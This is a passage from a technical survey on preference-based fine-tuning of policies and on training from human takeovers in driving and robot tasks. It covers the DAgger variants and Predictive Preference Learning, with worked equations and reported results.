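SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it never did much better than the starting model. The experiment used β = 0.01, a weak penalty that lets DPO drift further.

The theory of over-optimisation turns on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy would choose. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it for each prompt by

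C(π) = Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and lower values mean better coverage. Suppose that distribution gives A half the time, B 49.9 percent of the time and C 0.1 percent. A policy that always chooses A has a value of 2, and one that always chooses C has a value of 1,000. To guarantee that DPO does nearly as well as the first policy, existing theory needs enough data for the worst-covered policy, the one with a value of 1,000. A *pessimistic* method, which distrusts poorly covered responses, needs only enough for the policy it is competing with.

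Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then chooses each response in proportion to the lowest probability any of these policies gives it, apart from a correction for differences in scale. If one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling, PEPO chooses the first response 71 percent of the time and each of the others 14 percent. A response therefore stays unlikely if only one policy gives it a high probability, perhaps by accident.

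The proof covers problems with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate probability for each, which is far simpler than a neural network. Barla and colleagues also ran PEPO on language models, choosing one token at a time to save computation. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through UltraFeedback and then dropped sharply on every model shown, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best pass, PEPO won 76.1 percent of comparisons on a Llama model, against 70.7 for χPO and 69.7 for DPO with a supervised term. On Mistral-7B, PEPO won 87.2 percent, χPO 82.8 and DPO with the supervised term 72.4.

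χPO and DPO with a supervised term have guarantees of their own, but these require knowing, at least roughly, the distribution that produced the responses. UltraFeedback mixes responses from many models, including GPT-4, so the guarantees don't apply. They would be equally hard to apply to takeovers, because nobody knows the probabilities behind a person's steering. PEPO avoids this requirement, but it has to run several policies to produce each response, and it leaves no single network for later training.

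### When DPO matches reward-model training

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and the two-stage method aim for the same policy only if the reference policy is good enough. Let d₀ be the preferred response's lead in log-probability under the reference policy, and Δr its lead in reward. The formula for the best policy in the two-stage method gives a lead of

d\* = d₀ + Δr/β

This is positive only if d₀ is greater than −Δr/β. With d₀ = −5, Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best policy has a lead of −3 and produces the rejected response 20 times as often as the preferred one. Under the two-stage method's objective, this is the best balance between reward and staying close to the reference policy.

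The counterexample starts from this policy and shifts a little more probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. This lowers the DPO loss, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have different goals whenever the condition fails. But the counterexample assumes that every label for the pair favours the same response. With unanimous labels, widening the gap lowers the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.2 means only 55 percent of people choose the preferred response. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is smallest at a gap of 2, which gives the same lead of −3. Yang and colleagues' own formula for DPO's best policy also gives this value.

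The equivalence therefore depends on enough data, a flexible enough network, and labels that show how often people disagree. The reference policy determines whether the policy that both methods aim for favours the preferred response. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs failed their condition. Length probably explains some of these failures, because a longer response has a lower log-probability however good it is.

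A bad starting policy hurts DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues trained the starting model to imitate rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (unrelated to the contrastive method with the same initials), scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. It subtracts a margin from βg before computing the loss, so each pair influences the policy for longer. With an ordinary starting model, the two methods were only 1.5 points apart.

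The warning sign is a pair with a positive gap whose rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one. In takeover pairs, the person's action often starts out less likely than the policy's, because the policy has just proposed the action that the person overrode. Cloning some of the person's actions first, or using a smaller β, makes it easier for the preferred action to become the more likely one.

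### Losses without a reference policy

Removing the reference policy also removes a restraint. SimPO, a popular loss of this kind, compares the average log-probability per token and requires a margin m:

loss = −log logistic((β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − m)

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the core of this loss follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but that the length correction and the margin are practical additions. Without the length correction, the loss would use raw log-probabilities, which penalize longer answers, as they do in Contrastive Preference Optimization. For example, a preferred answer of 100 tokens averaging −1.0 each totals −100, while a rejected answer of 50 tokens averaging −1.2 each totals −60. The preferred answer gets the lower total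 even though it is more likely per token.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO scored 25.9 percent, slightly above DPO, while Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) scored 16.0 percent. The SimPO and CPO losses also differ in ways unrelated to length, so length may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

Çağatan and Akgün then tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. They replaced the penalty for leaving the reference policy with a bonus for varied output. At a learning rate that works well with the usual penalty, models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised. The 2.8-billion model failed to beat its starting point even at much lower rates. The smallest model improved at a low rate, but it improved about as much without the bonus. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output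 is, rose in the runs that went wrong and fell in the stable ones, so a rise may be a useful warning. They ran each setting only once.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works on fixed datasets because the data and the margin partly replace the missing reference policy. If so, dropping the reference policy is riskier when the policy being trained keeps producing its own training data, as it does in takeover training.

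### Penalising individual tokens

DPO gives a whole response one label, although a single wrong number can spoil an otherwise sound calculation. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) adds a penalty on individual tokens of the rejected response. It scores each token by how much more likely it has become than under the reference policy, and treats any decrease as zero or close to it. It flags a token as risky if its score exceeds the median by more than κ times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. If five tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, the median is 0.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1. With κ = 3 the threshold is 0.5, and only the last token exceeds it. The weight of the penalty grows during training, once the policy has learned the broad preferences.

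Ji and Wan report a 10.6 percent relative improvement over DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with about 5 percent more computing time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 20 percent of the pairs, performance fell by 2.9 percent. But a token that has become more likely isn't necessarily the one that made the response bad. The penalty also acts only on rejected responses, so it doesn't directly stop the preferred response from losing probability.

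### What to log

These failures look different in the logs, provided that the training code records more than the loss.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred log-probability | average and lowest tenth over a fixed set of pairs | falls below its starting value |
| Rejected log-probability | the same pairs | accounts for nearly all the growth in the gap, or stays above the preferred one |
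| Margin, βg | training pairs and held-out pairs separately | grows on training pairs only |
| Distance from the reference policy | average of log(π/π₀) over new responses from the policy | keeps rising without better results |
| Success on held-out tasks | run the policy and judge what it does | falls while the loss falls |

The margin is the easiest of these to misread. In the worked example it reaches 1.8, which looks good, and only the log-probability of the preferred response shows the problem. Engineers must measure the distance on responses that the current policy has just produced. Averaging the log-ratios of the two recorded responses in that example gives −11, and a distance can't be negative. If the loss has no reference policy, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the starting model to measure the distance.

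Developers should keep the version of the policy that performs best on held-out tasks. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss gave a worse model than one from another point in the same run. Testing a language model means having someone other than the training labeller judge new answers, while testing a car means counting completed routes and collisions on roads that were not in the training data.

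## Running a training session in which a person can take over

A takeover can happen only while the policy is running and someone is watching, whereas people can compare recorded clips at any time. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance who triggers a takeover, what the person sees, how control passes between the policy and the person, and what the computer records. Most current set-ups derive from DAgger, a procedure that stopped a trained policy from driving its kart off the track in a racing game.

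### From labelling every state to taking the wheel

DAgger works in rounds. In the first, the expert drives and the policy learns to copy the recording. In each later round the current policy drives, the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches, and the policy trains again on all the labels so far. Ross and colleagues also let the expert do some of the driving. In round i, each action comes from the expert with probability pᵢ and from the policy otherwise:

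πᵢ = pᵢ π_expert + (1 − pᵢ) π_policy

The expert's share starts at 1 and shrinks, so that poor early policies don't fill the data with states that a better policy would never visit. In practice, dropping the share to zero after the first round often worked best.

The labels now cover states that the policy reaches by itself, which changes the bound on the damage. Let ε be the policy's error rate in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert drives from then on. Then

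J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

For a minute of driving with T = 1,200, one error in ten thousand steps and u = 5, the added cost is at most 0.6, compared with 144 for behaviour cloning. The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

DAgger is awkward for human experts, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain. If the policy does all the driving, the person turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. If control switches at random from step to step, the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering and leads people to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person instead decides when to take control and keeps it until they hand it back:

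executed action = g(x) π_person(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_policy(o)

Here g is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise, x is the full situation, and o is the part of x that the policy observes. Only the steps under human control are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions, then had five more rounds of training. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the driver had little control, and they suspect that the driver's labels had got worse. They also tested a real car with simulated obstacles, driving about a kilometre per method. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this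 was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

### Which states end up in the data

During such a session, neither the person nor the policy fully determines what the car does. Cai and colleagues write the resulting mixture as

π_mixed(a | s) = π(a | s) (1 − I(s, a)) + π_person(a | s) G(s)

I(s, a) is 1 if the person would reject action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. G(s) is the probability that the policy proposes an action the person rejects in state s. Suppose that behind the parked van the policy holds straight 70 percent of the time and steers out 30 percent, and the person always replaces holding straight with steering out. Then G is 0.7, and the car steers out with probability 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

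Data from this mixture suit the learner because the policy's own driving brought the car to the van, and the person supplies actions in the states where the policy's proposals are unacceptable. As the policy improves, G falls and the states in the data become more like those the policy would visit on its own.

The mixture also keeps some situations out of the training data. In the example, the car never holds straight in training, so the data don't show what to do half a second after that mistake, and the policy will first encounter that situation when nobody is there to take over.

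### Who triggers the takeover

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch constantly, so researchers have looked for ways to let the system request help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes choosing between these arrangements as a trade-off among coverage, safety and expert effort.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when a state is novel or risky. A state is novel if several policies, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about the action, and risky if a separate network estimates that the policy is unlikely to finish the task. The risk estimate catches familiar states that demand precision, such as when a ring has to go over a peg. The supervisor chooses a target rate of requests, for example 1 percent of steps, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1 percent of the states visited so far would exceed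 each one.

On a simulated ring-and-peg task, the policy trained this way succeeded in 73 of 100 tests, against 57 for HG-DAgger. It needed fewer takeovers per episode (0.88 against 1.49) but more human actions (43.6 against 20.3), because each takeover lasted longer. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of takeovers × (L + actions per takeover)

where L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, measured in steps. This gives 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula puts no price on watching, which is HG-DAgger's main cost.

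That burden showed when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session when they requested help and 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to take over. With ThriftyDAgger, people also had time to find 33 pairs in a memory card game. Much of the gain is presumably because watching three robots at once is hard, so it may not carry over to one person supervising one car.

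The timing of a request also affects how much the policy learns from it. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the moment of takeover in a simulated drawer-opening task while keeping the number of expert actions fixed. After training, the policy succeeded 42 percent of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78 percent if at step 80. An expert who takes over immediately uses many of those actions on movements that the policy already performs well. If the takeover comes very late, the expert must first use some of them to undo the robot's mistake.

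TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold after each takeover. If the expert's first movement reverses what the robot was doing, the request came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request came too early, so the method raises it. The method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings. However, Zhao and colleagues used a programmed expert, and they used a fixed rule that reacted to failures in place of a human deciding when to step in, so these results don't show that the method has better timing than an attentive person.

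In preference pairs, a takeover that the system requested is weaker evidence that the policy's proposal was bad than a takeover the person started. A person who takes over unprompted has objected to something, but one who answers a request may have had no objection and might have done exactly what the policy was about to do.

### What the person sees and how control passes

In Kelly and colleagues' tests with a real car, the person teaching the policy could see the simulated obstacles and had a spare steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched the actual road. Some newer systems also display the policy's predicted path so that people can take over sooner.

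People often see more than the policy does. If someone brakes for a pedestrian whom the car's sensors miss, the action is correct, but the policy cannot learn when to repeat it. Designers can limit such cases by showing the person only what the policy observes, though this is a poor idea if the person is also responsible for safety.

Taking control should require no thought. In the same car, the person could take over just by turning the wheel and give control back by pressing a button. ThriftyDAgger returns control automatically once the person's and the policy's actions are close and the estimated risk is below its median. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, so control doesn't switch back and forth near a single threshold.

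A third arrangement shares control during the takeover. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, execute a weighted average:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

The policy's weight α is larger when the person's and the policy's actions point in similar directions and the robot is in a familiar state, and smaller when the person pushes harder on the controls. If α is 0.5 and the person steers at 0.6 while the policy proposes 0, the robot steers at 0.3. When two of the researchers gave the corrections, policies trained on blended actions did at least 30 percentage points better than HG-DAgger on two real-world tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds. Changes of control were also 57 percent smoother.

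Blending makes preference pairs harder to construct, because the executed command, 0.3, matches neither the person's command nor the policy's. It could serve as the preferred action, but measuring how far the person and the policy disagreed requires both original commands.

### What to record, including actions the robot never took

HG-DAgger's training data contain the observations and the person's actions from each takeover. This is enough for behaviour cloning, but a preference pair also includes the action the policy would have taken. The policy must therefore keep computing actions after the person takes control, and the computer must save them, even though they no longer reach the motors.

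| What to save | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy observed | van ahead, car in mid-lane | the state in the pair |
| The policy's proposal at every step | hold straight, speed up | the rejected action |
| The person's command | steer out, slow down | the preferred action |
| The action actually executed | a blend of the two | explains how the car moved |
| Who had control, and when it changed | person, steps 412 to 431 | locates the takeover |
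| The policy's version and uncertainty | round 3, high disagreement | identifies the source of the proposal and helps set thresholds |
| The person's reason | "too close to the van" | shows what prompted the takeover |

If nobody saved the proposals, engineers can sometimes reconstruct them by running the policy on the recorded observations. They need the exact version that was in control at the time. Even with that version, the reconstructed proposal may differ from the one the person overrode if the policy samples its actions.

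In a takeover, the person has clearly rejected only the policy's first proposals. A second later, the car is in a state that the person steered it into, and the policy may now propose the same action as the person. TimelyDAgger's check for agreement between the two would be useful here as well, because recording a preference makes little sense if the person steers at 0.30 and the policy proposes 0.31.

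Kelly and colleagues also logged how much an ensemble of policies disagreed at the moment of each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above this threshold as from states below it. Researchers can therefore also use a log of takeovers to find where a policy remains unsafe.

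### Where the mistake was

People take time to react. If a driver needs 0.8 seconds to notice the car drifting towards the van and turn the wheel, then at ten steps a second the takeover comes eight steps after the drift became visible, and the cause may be earlier still. A pair recorded at the takeover compares two actions in a state that is already bad, so the policy learns from it how to recover from the drift but not how to avoid it.

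Moving the pair back eight steps doesn't solve the problem, because the person's sharp swerve was right for the later state but would be far too strong for the earlier one, where nobody demonstrated an action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, instead mark the steps just before a takeover as bad without naming a better alternative. With a one-tenth-scale car, they marked the last 15 steps because the car planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. Those 15 steps usually lasted much longer than the driver's reaction time.

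Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react to it quickly. A takeover may then come too late to prevent an accident.

### What it means when nobody steps in

The steps before those 15 are also informative, because the person was watching and let the car continue. Spencer and colleagues treat these steps as "good enough", which is weak approval because the person might have driven differently but seen no need to take over. Their method learns a cost function that gives these steps a cost below a threshold and bad steps a cost above it. The function also gives the person's actions during a takeover a lower cost than the alternatives.

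The approval made the small car drive more smoothly when it learned a right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 223 human actions and the new method with 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a human driver. Takeovers consist largely of abrupt recoveries, so a policy that learns mainly from them also drives abruptly. Preference pairs from takeovers could cause the same problem unless training includes some ordinary driving.

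A lack of intervention is weaker evidence that the policy is doing well when the supervisor is tired, distracted or too trusting. Its meaning also depends on how strict the supervisor is. Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of a simulated expert and found that the policy learned most from a moderately strict one. A very strict expert kept the car out of the varied states it could have learned from, and a very lenient one rarely corrected it.

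### Working out why someone took over

A takeover shows when a person objected and what they did next, but not what they objected to. If a driver steers out and slows down behind a van, the reason could be the distance, the speed or a door that was about to open. The timing of the takeover is a clue. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that requires precision, and to give control back once the robot is through it.

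In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the person to explain each takeover. Their system works with a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and leaves that policy's parameters unchanged. For each takeover, it saves the steps just before, the person's correction, the steps after the person returns control, and a short explanation such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".

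A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then identifies the relevant objects and writes a small program with two main parts. One specifies when the correction applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug. The other calculates a cost, such as how far the mug tilts. The program must pass two checks against the recording:

- The average cost must be higher before the takeover than during the correction, and higher than after the person lets go.
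- The cost must exceed a trigger threshold at least once before the takeover.

The second check is easy to pass because the threshold is the lowest cost recorded in those same steps while the correction applied. If either check fails, the model revises the program. Later, when the cost exceeds the threshold, the robot samples several possible movements from its policy, predicts their results and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

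With three to six corrections per task, real robots using OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0 percent of the task stages, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, eight corrections gave 84 percent success in new arrangements of the objects. Fine-tuning the policy on takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, reached 28 percent, though the paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether this took the same number of corrections or three times as many. In simulation, OopsieRecover also had the advantage of using the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each movement.

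Bahety and colleagues point out that the programs can describe only spatial relations, so they can't represent a complaint that the robot gripped too hard. The system also can't recover if none of the sampled movements would help. Even so, the results suggest that a few words of explanation may help more than many additional takeovers, at least when the reason for the takeover is visible to a camera.

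### Workload and the quality of corrections

The simplest measure of an operator's work is the intervention rate, which *Easy-IIL* (2026) defines as the share of actions in the dataset that a human took. The rate leaves out the time spent watching, so studies often add a questionnaire. The one in *Easy-IIL* averages ratings from 0 to 100 for mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration.

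People differ widely in how often they step in. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each trained a robot to hang up a mug, over three rounds of 25 episodes. The table shows the share of time each operator was in control.

| Operator | After round 1 | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

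The last column includes the first round, so it understates the change. If the rounds were equally long, the operators' shares in the second and third rounds averaged about 10, 13 and 14 percent, and most of the initial difference had disappeared. A falling share usually means the policy is improving, but it could also mean the operator has become more tolerant. Tests without a person at the controls can show which is happening.

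Operators also differ in the quality of their corrections. Smith and colleagues had 14 people with little robotics experience correct a robot using both HG-DAgger and blended control. Blending made data collection faster, and these results were about 13 times as likely if the method affected speed as if it didn't. They found no difference in how people rated their workload or the experience, though a study of 14 people could easily miss a small difference. With either method, policies improved less when trained on the novices' corrections than on the experts'.

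The problem a poor correction causes depends on how training uses it. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy it as if it were the right action. Using it in a preference pair requires only that it was better than the policy's proposal, but a direct preference update still tends to make a clumsy correction more likely. The preference label is wrong if the correction was worse than the proposal, which can happen when a novice takes over too early.

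## Copying a takeover's preference to predicted future states

Takeover data leave out the situations that a takeover prevents, such as the moment after the car has kept driving straight towards the parked van. When people can see the policy's intended path, they take over sooner and keep the car further from danger, so the data leave out even more of these situations.

Cai and colleagues designed Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) to fill the gap by predicting where the car would have gone without the takeover and recording the person's preference in those states as well. The *preference horizon*, L, is the number of predicted states to which PPL copies each preference.

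### The algorithm, step by step

PPL divides the drive into blocks of H = 10 steps, or one second.

1. At the start of a block, the policy proposes an action. A predictor computes the path the car would follow if it repeated that action for all ten steps.
2. The screen shows the path as dots, green if it is safe and red if it ends in a collision. The person decides whether to take over.
3. If the person does nothing, the policy drives and chooses a new action at every step.
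4. If the person takes over, the computer saves each state s and the person's action a_h for behaviour cloning. It also samples the action a_n that the policy would have taken in s, and predicts the next L states that repeating a_n would lead to.
5. The computer stores a preference for a_h over a_n in s and in each of the L predicted states. The policy trains on these data while the session continues.

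Both actions in a pair come from the current state. Nobody asks the person what they would do in the predicted states, and PPL doesn't check what the policy would propose there.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, the policy proposes a steering value of 0 and the person steers at 0.3. With L = 4, PPL records that 0.3 is better than 0 at the car's real position and at one, two, three and four metres further along the straight line towards the van.

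Each human step therefore yields five pairs, and a ten-step takeover yields 50. Ten of these are for states the car was in, and the other 40 are inferred. All 50 use the same ten human actions, so the inferred pairs cover more situations but add no new demonstrations. In the test with real drivers, 2,900 human steps would give 14,500 pairs, of which 11,600 are inferred.

Even the pairs from real states are partly guesses, because PPL records them at every step of a takeover without checking whether the policy now agrees with the person. It stores any difference between their actions five times, however trivial.

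### What the policy trains on

The loss is the sum of two averages:

loss = average over pairs of [−log logistic(β log π(a_h | s′) − β log π(a_n | s′))] + average over human steps of [−log π(a_h | s)]

Here s′ is any state in the preference data, real or predicted, and β is 0.1. The first average is the preference term from Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), and the second is the behaviour cloning term. Because the preference term is an average, storing five pairs per step spreads the same total weight over more states instead of making the term five times as strong.

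The original CPO loss clones the preferred side of every pair, whereas PPL clones the person's actions only in states where the person took them. An action copied to a predicted future state can be a poor target for cloning. For example, steering at 0.3 may no longer be enough to get past the van from four metres closer. A preference for 0.3 over 0 can still be correct there, but cloning 0.3 would teach the policy to clip the van.

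### Predicting the path

The most accurate predictor in these experiments is the simulator itself, run forward with the proposed action repeated. A real car has no such simulator, so Cai and colleagues also tried a rule-based predictor built on the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, each time step Δt changes the position (x, y) and the heading θ as follows:

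x → x + v cos θ Δt

y → y + v sin θ Δt

θ → θ + (v / ℓ) tan φ Δt

Here v is the car's speed, φ the angle of its front wheel and ℓ the distance between its axles. At 10 metres a second, with ℓ = 2.5 metres and the wheel turned by 3 degrees, the car's heading changes by about 12 degrees and it moves about a metre sideways in one second.

The rule-based predictor assumes that all other traffic stands still. With a simulated expert in place of a person, the policy completed 78 percent of its test drives when PPL trained it with this predictor, and 81 percent when PPL used the simulator's own predictions. The assumption probably does little harm because the preference pairs cover only 0.4 seconds.

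Cai and colleagues also added random noise to the predicted states. In driving, PPL still beat every other method when the noise was a quarter as large as the state. In a task where a robot arm fits a ring over a peg, PPL kept its lead only when the noise was no more than an eighth as large as the state.

A more basic weakness is that the predicted path assumes the policy repeats one action for a second. At the start of a bend, a small steering input held for that long would take the car off the road, even if the policy would steer further at the next step. The preview then shows a danger that doesn't exist. If the person takes over because of it, PPL records preferences against an action that was fine.

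The predictor must also supply everything the policy would observe in the new position, which in MetaDrive is 259 sensor values. A policy that drives from camera images would need predicted images, which are much harder to produce.

### How far to copy a preference

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained policy can be than the person. With J as the expected return, so that higher is better, the bound is

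J(person) − J(policy) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist]

The preference horizon affects two of these quantities:

- δ_dist is the distance between the states the trained policy visits and the states in the preference data.
- δ_pref is the average distance between the recorded pairs and the pairs one would get by asking the person and the policy afresh in each state.

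Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The optimisation error ε is the policy's preference loss minus that of the person's own policy. U is the largest difference in long-run value between two actions in the same state, and M is the largest difference between their log-probabilities.

The proof starts from the standard result that the gap in return is the average advantage of the person's action over the policy's in the states the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Replacing those states with the ones in the preference data adds an error of at most 2Uδ_dist. In each state, the advantage is at most U times the distance between the person's and the policy's action probabilities. When β is small, the logistic loss is almost linear, and its average on ideal pairs measures how far apart the two policies are. Using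 copied pairs in place of ideal ones adds the δ_pref term.

A longer horizon L adds states the policy is heading for, which lowers δ_dist. But it also applies the person's action in states further from the one where they chose it, which raises δ_pref. The best L balances these two effects.

The theorem does not give the value of that L. The gap in return can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the expression in square brackets is below 1. At β = 0.1, a δ_pref of just over 0.07 makes that expression exceed 1. In driving, where almost no exact state occurs twice, a finite set of recordings has a distance close to 1 from any continuous distribution. The bound therefore supports the reasoning about the trade-off but gives no useful guarantee for the car.

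In practice, researchers have to choose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. Any L from 3 to 5 gave better results after 10,000 steps than the strongest competing method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), gave after 15,000. PVP also learns from takeovers, but trains a value function on them. Cai and colleagues used L = 4 for driving and L = 6 for the ring and peg. Each value tested requires a full training run, which is easy with a simulated expert but takes a lot of time and effort from a human one.

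### The driving test with real people

Five university students took part, all aged 20 to 30 with driving licences and video game experience. They practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. They were told to step in only when the predicted path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted.

The researchers trained five policies with each interactive method, for 10,000 steps each. Every policy then attempted 50 drives on unfamiliar roads with nobody supervising.

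| Method | Steps under human control | Successful test drives | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 90% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 71% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 62% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% | 40% |

Expert Intervention Learning, a method from Spencer and colleagues, marks the steps before a takeover as bad. People driving by themselves succeeded 95 percent of the time.

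PPL leads PVP by 30 percentage points, with standard deviations of 7 points for PPL and 8 for PVP, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. PPL also needed 41 percent fewer human steps, but this isn't a separate advantage, because people have fewer reasons to take over from a policy that learns faster. Part of the lead could come from the preview, if the people training the other methods didn't see it.

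The test measures how quickly each method learns. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports that PVP reached a return of 350 in MetaDrive after 37,000 steps. PPL's return after 10,000 steps was 325, and the human drivers' was 349. If the two set-ups are comparable, PVP can match the human drivers with enough training, and PPL's advantage is getting close much sooner. Two of PPL's three developers also worked on PVP, so they presumably knew how to run PVP well.

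### Results with simulated experts

Tests with people are slow and their results vary a great deal, so Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using neural networks as the experts, which they had trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. In driving, the expert took over for ten steps whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. Every interactive method used this rule, so a better preview can't explain PPL's lead here.

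| Task | Expert's own success | PPL | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83% | 80%, with 1,200 expert steps out of 6,000 | 56%, with 2,500 out of 10,000 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 84% | 80%, with 200 out of 2,000 | 58%, with 2,300 out of 4,000 |
| Fitting a ring over a peg | 60% | 51%, with 48,000 out of 200,000 | 35%, with 49,000 out of 200,000 |

The saving in expert effort varies widely between tasks. The simulated robot arm needed less than a tenth as many expert steps with PPL as with PVP to wipe the whiteboard. It needed about the same number with either method to fit the ring over the peg, but it succeeded more often with PPL.

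In the two robot tasks, the expert also had an unrealistic advantage. It took over when the predicted path would earn too little of the task's true reward, which a human supervisor can't calculate.

### Which parts of the method matter

Cai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PPL one at a time. These tests used the simulated driving expert and 10,000 steps of training.

| Version | Successful test drives | What it tests |
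|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81% | |
| Cloning term only | 42% | the value of the preference pairs |
| Preference term only | 4% | the value of cloning |
| Cloning the preferred actions in the preference data | 36% | whether the copied actions are good targets |
| Random rejected actions | 38% | whether the policy's actual proposal matters |
| Random preferred actions | 45% | whether the person's actual action matters |
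| DPO in place of CPO | 80% | the choice of loss |
| IPO in place of CPO | 35% | the choice of loss |
| SLiC-HF in place of CPO | 32% | the choice of loss |

Adding the preference pairs raised the success rate from 42 to 81 percent, with 1,800 expert steps instead of 2,000. The pairs contain no expert actions that cloning doesn't already use, so the improvement must come from the rejected actions, the predicted states or both.

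The predicted states don't help by themselves. Cloning the person's actions in those states gave 36 percent, no better than cloning them only in the states where the person took them. This fits the idea that a copied action can be better than the policy's proposal and still be the wrong action to imitate.

The rejected action has to be the one the policy proposed. When a random action replaced it, success fell to 38 percent, so the preference term gave no improvement over cloning alone. The policy probably wouldn't have taken most random actions anyway, so making them less likely changes little. With language models, by contrast, Pan and colleagues found that the choice of rejected response had little effect.

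When trained with the preference term alone, the policy almost never finished a drive, and the expert had to control the car for 5,800 of the 10,000 steps. Without the cloning term, nothing stops the policy from overshooting the person's steering, as in the one-step CPL example.

DPO worked as well as CPO, but it needed a reference policy. Cai and colleagues trained one to imitate 10,000 expert demonstrations, far more expert data than the rest of the training used. CPO's advantage here is therefore that it needs less expert data.

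IPO used the same reference policy and did much worse. One possible reason is that it sets the same target gap for every pair, however similar the two actions are. Suppose the policy's steering follows a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, and the target gap is 5. If the two steering values are 0.3 and 0, the policy can reach the target by shifting its average steering by 0.17. If they are 0.30 and 0.31, it would need a shift of 5, which is more than the whole steering range of −1 to 1. Takeovers produce many near-identical pairs once the policy's actions start to match the person's.

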